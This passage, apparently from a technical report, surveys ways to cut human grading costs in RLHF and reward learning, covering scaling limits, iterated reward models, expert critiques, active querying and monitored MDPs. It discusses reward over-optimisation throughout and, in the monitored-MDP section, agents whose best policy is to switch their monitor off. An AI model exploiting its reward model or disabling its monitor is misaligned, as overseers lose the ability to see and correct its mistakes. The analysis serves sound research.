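A developer with money for more human work could also collect all the extra judgements before training starts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that this pays off slowly. They treat training as the choice of one answer from many, where the true rewards of the answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, the improvement over the average answer is at most

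$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If $p=1$ and $K$ is large, 1,000 comparisons allow an improvement of up to $3.9\sigma$, and a million allow up to $5.4\sigma$, which is 38% more.

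The formula also implies that the divergence limit, which sets how far to train, should grow with $\log(pM)$. A lower limit leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a higher one risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for people, and the predicted curve fitted the results very closely. However, all the answers came from one fixed policy, and the proof assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose which answers to compare. Repeated rounds break this assumption because the later answers come from a policy that has already improved. The limit therefore applies to a single large batch, and a developer who spreads the same number of judgements over several rounds may beat it.

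In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model in four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), again using a larger reward model in place of people. In each round, the larger model compared pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. After the first round, the true score fell below zero when training pushed the policy far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at similar distances. Some over-optimisation remained, and most methods gained little after the third round.

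The best method trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Training on only the newest comparisons worked less well, as did training on a mixed sample of the same size. Old judgements are therefore worth keeping, although they are not enough by themselves.

The best method also restarted the policy from its original version in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, partly because their answers had become less varied and gave the algorithm less to choose from. Restarting uses more computing but no extra human time, so it is worthwhile when grading is the main expense. The drawback is that the policy has to relearn in each round what it had learned in the last.

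### Expert feedback on stories and research plans

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) comes closer to this kind of grading, because its expert scores each response as a whole from 0 to 100 and writes a detailed critique. The expert is a stronger AI model rather than a person, and the experiments are meant as a small-scale imitation of human experts supervising an AI.

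The experiments used two tasks. In one, Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert grader. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for a research proposal on AI alignment, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. A copy of the model in training graded most of the responses. The aim was to make this cheap grader agree with the expert while using as few expert grades as possible.

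Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded responses. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They counted these gains as 100% and measured every other method by the share of the gain it achieved. Further training made the responses too similar, so they chose the stopping point by hand. This means 100% is not a strict maximum.

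With the expert's instructions but no expert feedback, the cheap grader achieved 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for research plans before over-optimisation began.

Ye and Benton then tried to improve the grader in two ways. The first left its network unchanged and put the expert's feedback into its instructions:

1. The expert grades a sample of the policy's current responses.
2. Another prompt turns some of this feedback into a detailed marking guide. The researchers produce 10 or 20 versions and keep the three whose grades agree best with the expert's.
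3. The policy trains for 50 steps on the average grade under these three guides.
4. The expert grades about 100 new responses. If the average has not clearly fallen, training continues. If it has, the loop starts again with fresh feedback.

The checks are frequent because Ye and Benton, like Wolf and colleagues, found over-optimisation hard to reverse. But the checks also use up grades. Most of the expert's work went into the checks and into choosing between marking guides, and only a small part went into the feedback in the guides. For stories, the method achieved up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 expert grades, and nearly all of that came before the second update. For research plans, it did no better than the grader without feedback.

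The other approach trained the grader's network to reproduce the expert's whole evaluation, including the critique. This grader was more robust, so Ye and Benton collected new feedback and updated it at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 training steps, rather than waiting for over-optimisation. The runs that achieved the full gain used this fixed schedule, although the paper's abstract describes a loop that stops at the point of over-optimisation.

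| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the expert's scores | 100%, about 100,000 grades | 100%, about 100,000 grades |
| Cheap grader without feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Marking guides from feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer grades | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retrained grader, smaller batches | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
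| Retrained grader, largest batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The critiques made a large difference. When the grader learned only from the expert's scores, with as much data as in the largest batches, over-optimisation set in within 200 steps of every update. A grader that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that learned from both, at least with the smallest batches.

The saving is smaller when human experts write the critiques, because a critique takes much longer to write than a score. Suppose a person reads a story in four minutes, then takes one minute to choose a score or ten to write a critique. Scoring 100,000 stories takes about 8,300 hours. Critiquing a third as many takes about 7,800 hours, and critiquing a tenth as many takes about 2,300 hours, a saving of 72%. In the formula, the method lowers $f$ but raises $j$.

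The method also needs a large first batch of evaluations. Training the story grader on only a few of the expert's evaluations made it agree with the expert less than it had before this training, so even the smallest version started with 3,000. At 14 minutes each, a person would spend 700 hours on this batch before policy training began.

Checking whether a grader is good enough is also expensive. Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 expert grades to measure clearly how well the grader and the expert agreed on which responses to the same prompt were better. Of two similar graders, the one that agreed more with the expert was usually the better choice. But in some runs, the expert's scores were already falling while the agreement was still positive.

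Ye and Benton studied only two tasks, with one or two runs per method. Their expert was an AI, which doesn't tire as a human grader would, although its scores for the same story varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. A group of people might disagree more, and the grader would then need more feedback to learn what their judgments have in common.

In a further experiment, Ye and Benton trained a new policy from the beginning with each version of the story grader, one from each round of feedback. Near the start of training, all the graders agreed with the expert about equally well. After several hundred steps, the graders from later rounds agreed with the expert more than the earlier ones did. Training with the second- or third-round grader produced the full gain without further updates to the grader. Training with the first-round grader, which had seen only responses from the untrained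 policy, did not. The later graders had also learned from more feedback, so their advantage may not come only from that feedback being more recent.

If this holds for human grades, a developer could pay once for several rounds of grading and reuse the grader whenever the same model has to learn the same task again. A stronger starting model might write stories unlike any the grader was trained on, and people would have to grade some of those too.

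## Choosing which episodes a person grades

Once a reward model can fill in missing grades, somebody has to decide which episodes a person still grades. In 2016, Christiano described the general problem, which he called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees grades for only some of its episodes but has to do well in all of them. In one version, people grade a random selection of episodes. In another, the agent can request a grade at any time.

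An agent could apply an ordinary algorithm to the graded episodes and ignore the rest. If people grade 1% of the episodes, it would then need about a hundred times as many episodes to learn the same thing as if every episode were graded. It would also miss useful information in the ungraded episodes, such as how a shirt moves when a robot pulls on a sleeve, which the robot can learn without human judgement.

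Christiano suggested comparing algorithms by the measure

$$N + 1000F,$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes and $F$ is the number of grades. An algorithm that learns a task from 100,000 episodes with 500 grades gets 100,000 + 500,000 = 600,000. One that needs a grade for each of the 100,000 episodes gets 100.1 million, about 167 times as much.

This measure counts each grade as 1,000 episodes. That number corresponds to the ratio $\rho$ used earlier for robots and language models, so the total cost for any task is $N + \rho F$. The table applies the measure to 100,000 episodes. The last column shows how many times as many episodes a method could use, with people still grading 0.5% of them, before it cost as much as grading all 100,000.

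| Case | $\rho$ | Cost with 500 grades | Cost with every episode graded | Break-even increase in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's measure | 1,000 | 600,000 | 100,100,000 | 167 times |
| Office agent, half an hour per grade | 5.3 | 102,700 | 633,000 | 6.2 times |
| Language model, one minute per grade | 2.2 | 101,100 | 320,000 | 3.2 times |
| Laundry robot with an operator | 0.04 | 100,020 | 104,000 | 1.04 times |

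A clever rule for choosing which episodes to grade is hardly worth the trouble for the attended robot, because it would lose money if it slowed learning by more than 4%. Such a rule is worth far more when episodes are cheap and grades are expensive.

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, credit Christiano with discussing the idea and present what they believe is the first practical algorithm that applies it to large neural networks. In their version, the reward is available in some environments and missing in others. A laundry robot might get a grade for every attempt in the laboratory and none in customers' homes. The robot first learns in the laboratory by ordinary reinforcement learning. The algorithm then treats the robot's own laboratory attempts as demonstrations and looks for a reward function under which they would be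 likely, assuming that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$. The robot practises in the homes using that reward, while the algorithm keeps adjusting both the reward and the policy.

This worked better than using the laboratory policy unchanged or fitting a reward model directly to the laboratory rewards. Finn and colleagues intend the method for places where no grader can go. It does not reduce the grading in the laboratory, where they allow as many rewards as the training needs.

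### Uncertainty and the value of an answer

In active querying, the learning system chooses which behaviour a person judges. The simplest rule is to request a grade when the reward model's prediction is uncertain. If the model gives a folded shirt a 97% chance of passing, the grade will probably confirm the prediction, whereas at 50% either grade should change the model.

A reward model may predict a 50% chance that a grader will pass an episode for two reasons. It may have been trained on too few episodes with this kind of shirt, in which case another grade helps. Or it may have been trained on plenty, and graders pass half of them because the standard is vague. More grades wouldn't change the prediction in the second case, so a rule that uses only the prediction would keep selecting these shirts. Disagreement between several reward models, which Christiano and colleagues used to pick pairs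 of clips, can distinguish the two cases. If half of the models predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is 50%, but more grades should resolve the disagreement. If all of them predict 50%, more grades probably won't help.

Even a grade that teaches the model a lot can be worthless to the agent. It may concern a way of folding that the robot would never use again whatever the answer. Decision theorists therefore measure the expected value of information, which is the improvement a grade $y$ is likely to bring by changing what the agent does:

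$$\text{value of a grade} = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[V^\pi \mid y]\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[V^\pi].$$

$V^\pi$ is the average grade that policy $\pi$ earns. The first term is what the agent can expect if it sees the grade before choosing a policy, and the second is what it can expect if it chooses now.

Suppose a robot's usual way of folding shirts passes 70% of the time. A new way is equally likely to have a pass rate of 90% or 40%, so its expected pass rate is 65%, and without more information the robot should keep to the usual way. If the robot tries the new way once and the grader passes the shirt, the new way's expected pass rate rises to about 75%, and the robot should switch. If the shirt fails, the robot should return to the usual way, with its 70% pass rate. The trial shirt has a 65% chance of passing, so the expected pass rate after grading, averaged over both outcomes,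 is 73%. That is three points higher than without the grade, or six extra passes over the next 200 shirts. The grade is worth requesting if it costs less than six extra passes are worth.

### A robot hand and a restaurant guide

Two early systems used active querying to collect grades for whole episodes. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) taught a robot arm with a five-fingered hand to pick up a cardboard box weighted with metal bars. The robot had no camera image of the box and relied on the forces at its fingertips. Each trial had 150 attempts, in ten rounds of 15, and the robot updated its policy after each round.

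The reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction together with a standard deviation. For a summary $o$ of an attempt, here the fingertip forces, it predicts a mean rating $\mu(o)$ with standard deviation $\sigma(o)$. After each round of 15, the system looked for the attempt most likely to beat the best one rated so far, using

$$\text{PI}(o) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(o) - f(o^*) - \xi}{\sigma(o)}\right).$$

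$f(o^*)$ is the rating of the best attempt, $\Phi$ converts the fraction into a probability, and $\xi$ shifts the rule slightly towards exploration. The robot then repeated the chosen attempt for an expert, who rated it between −1,000 and 1,000. The system requested the rating only if $\sigma(o)$ was more than three times the estimated random variation in the expert's ratings. Once the top candidate failed that test or was an attempt the expert had already rated, the system requested no more ratings until the next round.

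The three trials took 6, 12 and 27 ratings, covering between 4% and 18% of attempts. The robot learned a successful grasp each time. In the third trial, a thumb joint broke after about 80 attempts. The old grasp no longer worked, the robot began producing forces that the reward model had not been trained on, and requests for ratings rose sharply. The ratings from the first trial were also enough to teach the robot to pick up a wooden pestle with no further human input.

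For comparison, Daniel and colleagues wrote a simple reward by hand that aimed for a certain total force. With this reward, the robot mostly learned to lift the box but not to keep it upright, which it did learn from the expert's ratings.

They chose their settings using a simulated arm, with a program giving noisy ratings. Of the four rules they tried, the one above required the fewest questions but led to slightly worse final performance than the others. A rule that more strongly favoured uncertain attempts required many more questions. Raising the threshold for asking from 1.3 to 1.5 times the random variation halved the number of questions and moderately reduced performance. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, added a rule called expected policy divergence, which, as its name suggests, is based on how much an answer would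 change the policy. They tried it on a real robot that had to swing up a pendulum.

The method saved little time, because rating all 150 attempts at ten seconds each would have taken only 25 minutes, and the system spent extra robot time repeating attempts for the expert. The method also depends on having a short list of measurements that capture what the expert cares about. Four or five fingertip forces may be enough for a grasp, but nobody has an equally short list for a legal memo.

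Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a telephone guide to about 150 restaurants in Cambridge. Like NJFun, it learned from calls by people with set tasks, in this case paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Unlike NJFun, it used the callers' own ratings as the reward:

1. When a call ends, a neural network condenses it into 64 numbers. The network had learned to do this from 8,565 earlier calls, without any ratings.
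2. A Gaussian process predicts the chance that the caller would call it a success.
3. If the prediction is between 15% and 85%, the system asks, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" In the first 50 calls, this range starts at 0 to 100% and narrows gradually, so early callers get the question more often.
4. The policy receives 20 points for a success, by the caller's answer or by the prediction, minus one point for each turn of the conversation.

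Su and colleagues trained three policies on 850 calls each. The system asked for a rating after 454 of the 2,550 calls, or 18%. Between calls 500 and 850, callers rated 90.9% of the calls as successful, compared with 87.1% for a system that learned from a rating after every call. The difference was statistically significant.

So the system did better with less than a fifth of the ratings. Su and colleagues think this is because the Gaussian process allows for careless ratings, while the other system treated every rating as correct. Some callers forgot part of their task and reported success anyway. If that explanation is right, the improvement came from the reward model and doesn't show that the system chose the right calls to ask about. Testing that would require a third system with the same reward model and the same number of ratings, taken from randomly chosen calls. Neither Su and colleagues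 nor Daniel and colleagues tested random selection.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) compares active querying with random selection in a study where people taught a robot a form of mini golf. Only they knew the score for each target. Each person compared 15 pairs of shots chosen by active querying and 15 chosen at random, in mixed order, to train the same kind of reward model. The model trained on the actively chosen pairs predicted the person's answers to further questions significantly better. A simpler linear reward model, trained on a third set of 15 pairs actively chosen for it, predicted significantly worse than the first model, so active querying did not make up for an unsuitable model.

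That evidence comes from real people, but on a small scale. Each person answered only five questions in the test set, and golf shots are much easier to compare than two-hour stretches of office work. The 2025 robot study by Muraleedharan and J H adds no human evidence, because a program answered the questions.

### Paying to see the reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented at a workshop in 2016, put a price on each observation. The agent receives a reward at every step but sees it only if it pays a cost $c$. In the simplest case, it chooses among a few options again and again, and its expected loss over $n$ rounds is

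$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option, $R_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays to see it and 0 otherwise.

Paying for grades makes small differences expensive to find. If two ways of folding differ in their pass rates by $\Delta$, it takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ grades to tell which is better. When grades are free, the robot loses only $\Delta$ each time it uses the worse way, so the total loss is about $1/\Delta$. When each grade costs $c$, the total loss is about $c/\Delta^2$. In the worst case, the loss over $n$ rounds therefore grows as $n^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

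This loss includes the payments, so an agent that achieves the $n^{2/3}$ rate cannot request grades faster than that. Again ignoring constants, the share of rounds with a grade falls from 10% over 1,000 rounds to 1% over a million.

Krueger and colleagues also show that the best strategy is to request grades for a while and then stop permanently. After a round without a grade, the agent knows no more than before and has fewer rounds left in which to use one, so if a grade wasn't worth requesting in that round, it won't be worth requesting later. This holds only because the options stay the same, whereas a changing policy keeps producing behaviour that nobody has graded.

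Calculating the value of one grade at a time can make an agent stop asking for grades too early. In the folding example, suppose the usual way passes 80% of the time instead of 70%. One pass raises the expected rate of the new way to only 75%, so each grade appears worthless because it can't change the robot's choice by itself. After two passes in a row, the expected rate is about 82% and the robot should switch.

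To deal with this, Krueger and colleagues estimate how many grades in a row it would take to change the agent's mind, written $\hat m$. The agent pays only if

$$c\,\hat m < \alpha \cdot \text{(expected loss from committing now)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting that controls how readily it pays. In the example, $\hat m$ is 2. Committing to the usual way would cost the robot 5 points on average, because there is a 50% chance that the new way is 10 points better. Over 200 shirts, that is 10 passes, so with $\alpha = 1$ the robot requests grades if two of them cost less than 10 passes. In experiments, this rule never quite beat the best alternative but held up better across different prices.

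For tasks with several steps, Krueger and colleagues add that an agent should not pay to learn about situations it cannot avoid. Every laundry episode starts with a crumpled shirt in a basket, so knowing how much graders like that moment would not help the robot choose what to do. In a test with many unavoidable situations, methods that estimated the value of information did better than methods that asked about every situation equally often. In another test, the same methods asked too many questions and did worse. When the price of asking was high and the task was difficult, an agent that never asked did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues call this work preliminary, and no people took part in it.

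In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) relate the problem to an older framework that treats the agent's beliefs as part of its situation. The agent can then plan several questions ahead, because each possible answer leads to a different set of beliefs.

In these models, a grader is always on call and answers at once. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that keeping someone on call is itself costly. If developers record the episodes, a person can grade the selected ones later.

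### When nobody may be watching

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more general model, in which a monitor controls whether the agent sees its reward and the agent's actions can influence the monitor. For example, the agent may have to press a button or walk to the supervisor to see its reward. If the supervisor goes home, the agent still has to do the task well, because its behaviour counts even when it gets no grade. Paying for a grade on request is a special case, which *Beyond Optimism* (2024) represents as an extra action called ASK.

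Some rewards may never become visible. If nobody works in the evening, the robot cannot learn what a grader would think of anything that happens only in the evening. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, make the agent assume the worst about such rewards. This alone would stop it from looking for rewards that are visible but hard to find, so they alternate between two kinds of episode. In most episodes, the agent pursues the highest reward under its cautious assumptions. In a few, it tries to see rewards it has never seen. It values an attempt to see such a reward by

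$$1 - e^{-\beta/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of times it has already tried without success. With $\beta = 3$, the value is 26% after 10 failed tries and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually gives up.

In small simulated worlds, this method beat the previous best algorithm in 43 of 48 tests and equalled it in the other five. Learning was much slower when the agent saw the reward only 5% of the time with the monitor on, and the theoretical guarantee contains a matching factor of 20 (1/0.05). Telling the agent in advance how the monitor worked reduced the training steps by about 30%. The method counts visits to each situation, so it cannot yet handle camera images. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) replaces the counts with function approximation, which lets an agent apply what it learned in monitored situations to unmonitored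 ones.

In several of the test worlds, monitoring reduces the agent's reward, and the best policy is to switch the monitor off. That makes sense if the agent has already learned the task. A developer who is still changing the policy would probably want to keep the monitor on, since otherwise nobody would see the new mistakes.

None of these experiments used human graders. They are most useful for showing what an agent should do about behaviour that people will never judge. A rule for ranking the available questions does not address that problem.

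### Picking the most informative pair of responses

Google DeepMind tested active querying on a much larger scale. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a language model with nine billion parameters from the company's Gemma series. Their raters compared two responses to the same prompt instead of grading one. The method works in batches of 64 prompts:

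1. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, all attached to the same large network, predicts for each pair how likely a rater is to choose the first response.
3. For each prompt, the method picks the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most and sends it to the rater.
4. The reward model learns from the 64 choices, and so does each member of the ensemble.
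5. The policy makes a small update. It learns from the pairs that the rater saw and from the pairs with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, including pairs from another 64 prompts for which the rater made no choice.
6. The updated policy answers the next batch.

The fifth step makes this a form of semi-supervised learning, since half of the prompts have no judgement from the rater.

A pair with an average prediction of 50% is chosen only if the networks disagree about it. In one example, the task was to classify a text about water in food as positive or negative. The networks disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a person's choice would provide almost no information. They disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral."

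Earlier methods that updated the policy this often tended to collapse after a number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant $\varepsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal. Without it, the signal is $p - \tfrac12$, where $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that the response wins, so responses that are likely to lose become less probable. Lower learning rates delayed the collapse but reduced performance.

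They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Which policy writes the responses | Which pair the rater sees | When training happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | the original one | random | once, after all the choices are in |
| Periodic | the latest retrained one | random | from scratch after every 400 batches (25,600 choices) |
| Online | the current one | random, out of 16 responses | after every batch |
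| Information-directed | the current one | the pair with the most varied predictions | after every batch |

They measured each policy by how often the rater preferred its responses to those of the original model. All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the information-directed algorithm did best. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it did as well as offline training did with 200,000. At a minute per choice, a person would need about 333 hours instead of 3,333.

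Part of this tenfold saving comes from selecting the pairs, and part from keeping the reward model up to date, as in the repeated rounds described earlier. The method gets choices about the current policy's responses and learns from them immediately, which the online algorithm also does, but with random pairs. The periodic algorithm doesn't help to separate the two effects at 20,000 choices, because it first retrains after 25,600.

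The method needs more computation than offline training for each choice the rater makes, but it needs fewer choices. It generates 32 responses per choice, counting the extra prompts, or 640,000 for 20,000 choices. Offline training generates four per choice, two for the rater and two for the policy update, or 800,000 for 200,000 choices.

A reward model, based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, made all of these choices in place of people. It scored each response and sampled its choice using probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model. The simulation did not include fatigue or any extra time a person would need for difficult pairs. The same reward model also judged the final policies, so the win rates would include any gain from exploiting its peculiarities.

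Each prompt also got a single response, not a long series of actions. Asghari and colleagues list AI agents and multi-turn conversations as future work. An agent would have to complete 16 long attempts at a task before the method could choose two to compare, which would be very expensive for a physical robot.

The abstract also mentions a thousandfold saving, with a million choices doing the work of a billion. This comes from fitting the curve

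$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates after $n$ choices and extending it. The training set had 200,000 prompts, so the prediction for offline training goes 5,000 times beyond the data. A slight error in the exponent $b$ would change the result enormously.

### Where active querying goes wrong

In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, choosing pairs by disagreement between reward models sometimes did worse than choosing at random. One reason this can happen is that the uncertainty estimates may be wrong. In the earlier example of a smooth shirt front that hides a crumpled sleeve, every reward model in an ensemble may give the shirt a high score. Because the scores agree, the system doesn't request a grade from a person.

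Su and colleagues' restaurant guide had this problem. No rating was requested for 2,096 calls, and callers considered 204 of these failures. The reward model classified only 52% of the 204 as failures, so the policy received the full 20 points for success on the other 98 or so. Because the policy improved during training, the model had seen mostly successful calls, and it came to predict success too confidently.

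A developer can guard against this by having people grade a random sample of episodes, however confident the model is. Asking about a random 5% of those 2,096 calls would have added 105 ratings to the 454 and caught about five of the failures that the model missed, enough to show that something was wrong.

The chosen questions may also be harder to answer. In another of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for the main reason behind a 1933 US government order on gold. The two responses with the most disagreement were long explanations, with about four times as many words in total as the two with the least, which were one sentence each. Selecting such pairs can lower $f$ in the formula for the grading hours but raise $w$. If people take four times as long to read the selected pairs, a method that needs a quarter as many choices saves no grading time.

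People also make more mistakes on close calls. If graders are wrong 30% of the time, a learner needs more than six times as many grades as it would with perfect graders, compared with 1.6 times as many at the 10% error rate used earlier. A rule that picks borderline episodes and raises the error rate from 10% to 30% would therefore have to be four times as efficient to offset the added errors. The simulated raters in most of these studies make random errors, but their answers take no extra time.

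Grading only the episodes the reward model is uncertain about also gives a misleading picture of how well the agent is doing. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 episodes. The reward model is confident about 800 of them, and 95% of those would pass. It is uncertain about the other 200, and half of those would pass. The true pass rate is 86%, but people who grade only the uncertain episodes will see a 50% pass rate. As the agent improves, the system selects new uncertain episodes, so the graded pass rate could stay at 50% throughout training.

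Developers can correct for this if every episode has a known chance of selection. They divide each result by that chance, so a pass from a group where people graded one episode in twenty counts as twenty passes. If they grade half of the uncertain episodes and 5% of the others, they will see about 50 passes out of 100 and 38 out of 40. The estimate is then 50 × 2 + 38 × 20 = 860 passes out of 1,000, which is correct. Its standard error is three percentage points, about the same as for an estimate from 140 episodes chosen at random.

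The correction fails if the rule never selects the confident cases, because those cases then have no grades to weight. A separate random sample is simpler, like the roughly 100 new responses that Ye and Benton's expert graded at each check, but it adds to the grading done for training. If people grade 500 episodes for training and another 100 at each of ten checks, the checks account for two thirds of the grades.

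## What the grader is asked and how long the grader has

Choosing episodes well reduces the number of grades. A developer can also try to learn more from each minute of a grader's time by changing the question or the time allowed to answer it. This changes $w$ and $j$ in the formula for the grading hours, as well as the number of graded episodes the learner needs, because the learner learns more from a better answer.

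### How much one answer can tell the learner

Information theory measures answers in bits. If the possible answers have probabilities $p_i$, one answer carries at most

$$-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

bits. A pass-or-fail grade carries 1 bit if both results are equally likely, and a five-level rating carries $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, if all five levels are. When only 2% of attempts pass, a pass-or-fail grade carries 0.14 bits on average. A five-level rating carries 1.1 bits if 80% of attempts get the same level and 5% get each of the others.

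Inconsistent grading lowers these figures. If half the attempts are good, a grader who is wrong 10% of the time provides 0.53 bits per pass-or-fail grade. A grader who rates on five levels but picks a neighbouring level 40% of the time provides about 1.1 bits per rating. The finer scale is worth using if a rating takes less than twice as long as a pass-or-fail grade. This is surely true for a four-minute laundry video, since the grader has to watch the video either way, but for a two-second clip the extra time spent choosing a level could cancel the gain.

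### Ratings and comparisons in tests with people

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained reward models on ratings of short clips. The model predicts a total reward for each clip, rescaled to a number $\tilde R$ between 0 and 1. Boundaries $B_0=0$ to $B_n=1$ divide this range into $n$ levels, and the predicted chance that the person picks level $i$ is

$$Q(i)=\frac{e^{-k(\tilde R-B_i)(\tilde R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j} e^{-k(\tilde R-B_j)(\tilde R-B_{j+1})}}.$$

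The product in the exponent is negative only if $\tilde R$ lies between a level's two boundaries, which makes that level the most likely one. A larger $k$ corresponds to a more consistent rater. The method sets the boundaries so that each level contains as many clips as the rater assigned to it, which lets it learn from both strict and lenient raters.

Twenty people who did not know the tasks tested the method on simulated robots. Seven taught a cheetah to run, seven taught a swimmer to swim, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. They gave 14.03 ratings a minute (4.3 seconds each) and 8.7 comparisons a minute (6.9 seconds each). For the cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the clips looked similar.

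The participants found rating less demanding but liked the two methods equally. The cheetah learned about equally well from both, and the swimmer learned somewhat better from ratings. White and colleagues also report a consistent advantage for ratings on both tasks, but that result comes from the three best participants on each task and from single runs in which one of the researchers gave the feedback.

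Since people had only two ratings to choose from, this was a test of pass or fail against comparisons. Speed doesn't settle the matter, because Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. If a grader is wrong with probability $e$, a learner needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many answers as with a perfect grader, which is where the earlier factors of 1.6 and 6 come from. The value of a minute is therefore proportional to

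$$u=\frac{(1-2e)^2}{t},$$

where $t$ is the time per answer in minutes. At the speeds in this study, if people got 10% of comparisons wrong, ratings would still teach more per minute unless people got more than about 18% of them wrong.

The evidence for using more than two levels is weaker. One of the researchers rated the cheetah on scales of two to eight levels, with three runs for each scale. Three to seven levels worked better than two or eight. In simulations with computed ratings, more levels helped a two-legged walker learn but made a four-legged robot learn worse.

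A weakness of the 2024 method is that it pulls the predicted rewards of all clips on a level towards the middle of that level, although one "good" clip may be much better than another. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use only the order of the levels. Their method, R4, picks one clip from each level, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and minimises

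$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(\hat R_i-c_i)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the person's rating, from 0 to $n-1$, and $\hat R_i$ is the clip's predicted rank. If the model ranks clips rated 0, 1 and 2 in the order 0, 2, 1, the loss is $\tfrac23$. Training needs a smoothed version of the ranks, because an exact rank doesn't respond to small changes in the rewards. Any reward function that puts the levels in the right order has a loss of zero, so the levels need not be evenly spaced, as they are in Elahi and colleagues' formula.

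Kharyal and colleagues prove that the person's true reward function is always among the solutions if the ratings contain no mistakes. In their test with people, eight participants rated 100 clips in one or both of two simulated robot tasks, using scales they chose themselves. The scales had between 4 and 12 levels, and some levels contained only one clip.

People often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores on the simulator's own reward. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people have preferences the simulator's reward leaves out, but inconsistent rating could produce the same pattern. R4 still learned faster and reached higher rewards than the 2024 method in both tasks. Participants rated their workload 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The experiment compared two ways of learning from the same ratings, so it doesn't show whether a rating scale with 4 to 12 levels is better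 than pass or fail.

For online training, R4 can also change the scale as the agent improves. It starts with several levels for different kinds of bad behaviour and later merges them into one. This would help early in training, when pass-or-fail grades may all be fails. So far, this part has had only simulated tests, as is common in the field. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review that found that, between 2012 and 2024, researchers tested fewer than half of the proposed preference-learning algorithms on people other than themselves.

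### Labels for single steps

Labelling every step of an episode takes longer than grading the whole episode, but a learner may need fewer labelled episodes. In their simulated robot study, Konyushkova and colleagues compared the success labels described earlier with labels for every step of only 16 to 47 successful episodes per task. The best methods using each kind of label did about equally well. The researchers concluded that step labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 successful demonstrations, but could compensate for having only 20 to 50.

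The simulator supplied the step labels too, so the human time has to be estimated. Depending on the task, the step-labelled sets had between a sixth and a twelfth as many episodes as the sets with whole-episode grades. Step labels save time if labelling all the steps of an episode takes less than roughly six to twelve times as long as grading it. That was probably true here, because each label only recorded whether the task was solved at that moment. If a solved task stays solved, a person only has to mark when it was solved. Judging the quality of each of up to 400 steps would take longer.

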